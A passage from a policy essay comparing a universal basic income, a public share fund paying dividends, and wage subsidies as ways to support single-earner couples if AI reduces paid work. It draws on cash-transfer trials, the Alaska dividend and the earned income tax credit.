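Leaving other taxes aside, either would be just enough for the one-earner couple. But the equal payment also protects a family whose earner loses the job, and the subsidy rewards a second job as much as the first. The equal payment would no longer cover the shortfall if couples gave up so many jobs that fewer than half of adults worked and profits shrank in proportion. The payment would fall less if AI kept producing without those workers.

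Paying about 270 million American adults a basic income of $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion today, around 60% of all federal revenue. Most households would get part of their own taxes back, so the net cost would be lower, but tax rates would still have to rise a great deal. A boom in profits would make the policy more affordable if governments managed to tax them.

Recent trials suggest that few people stop working when they get such a payment. A German trial gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and its 2025 results showed no reduction in their working hours. However, they all lived alone, so the trial can't show what a second earner would do. In a larger American trial, whose main results came out in 2024, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut back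 by a similar amount. Reductions of that size would not produce many single-earner couples. But a permanent payment could have a larger effect, and no trial of this size can show how employers and landlords would respond if everyone received one.

A public fund that owned shares could pay the same dividend to every adult without a new tax each year. At a 4% return, it would need $360,000 in shares to pay one couple $14,400 a year. Existing schemes provide far less. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. In October 2025, Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI changed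 the economy very quickly. Such a fund would help families most if it bought its shares before the boom raised their price. Politicians could still reduce the payments, and in Alaska they have often paid out less than the original formula required.

Wage subsidies cost less if they go only to people on low pay. Oren Cass has proposed paying workers half of the gap between their hourly wage and a target. With a target of $30, someone earning $20 an hour would get another $5. Employers might keep some of the money by offering lower wages, and a worker whom AI has replaced would get nothing. The main American wage subsidy, the earned income tax credit, shrinks as a couple's combined income rises, which can discourage the second partner from working. Nada Eissa and Hilary Hoynes found that expanding it lowered married women's employment by about one percentage point.

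The partner at home would also care who receives the money. Rathbone told the Commons in 1942 that she wanted mothers and children recognised as "human beings, with their own feet on the floor of God's earth". An equal payment to each adult comes closer to this than a higher wage for the earner, because the partner without a job keeps it after a divorce. Critics worry that it would still be women who used it to leave work. The Institute for Family Studies proposes crediting parents at home with up to five years of their former pay in Social Security. That would protect their pension, but not the wage they could earn if they had to return to work.
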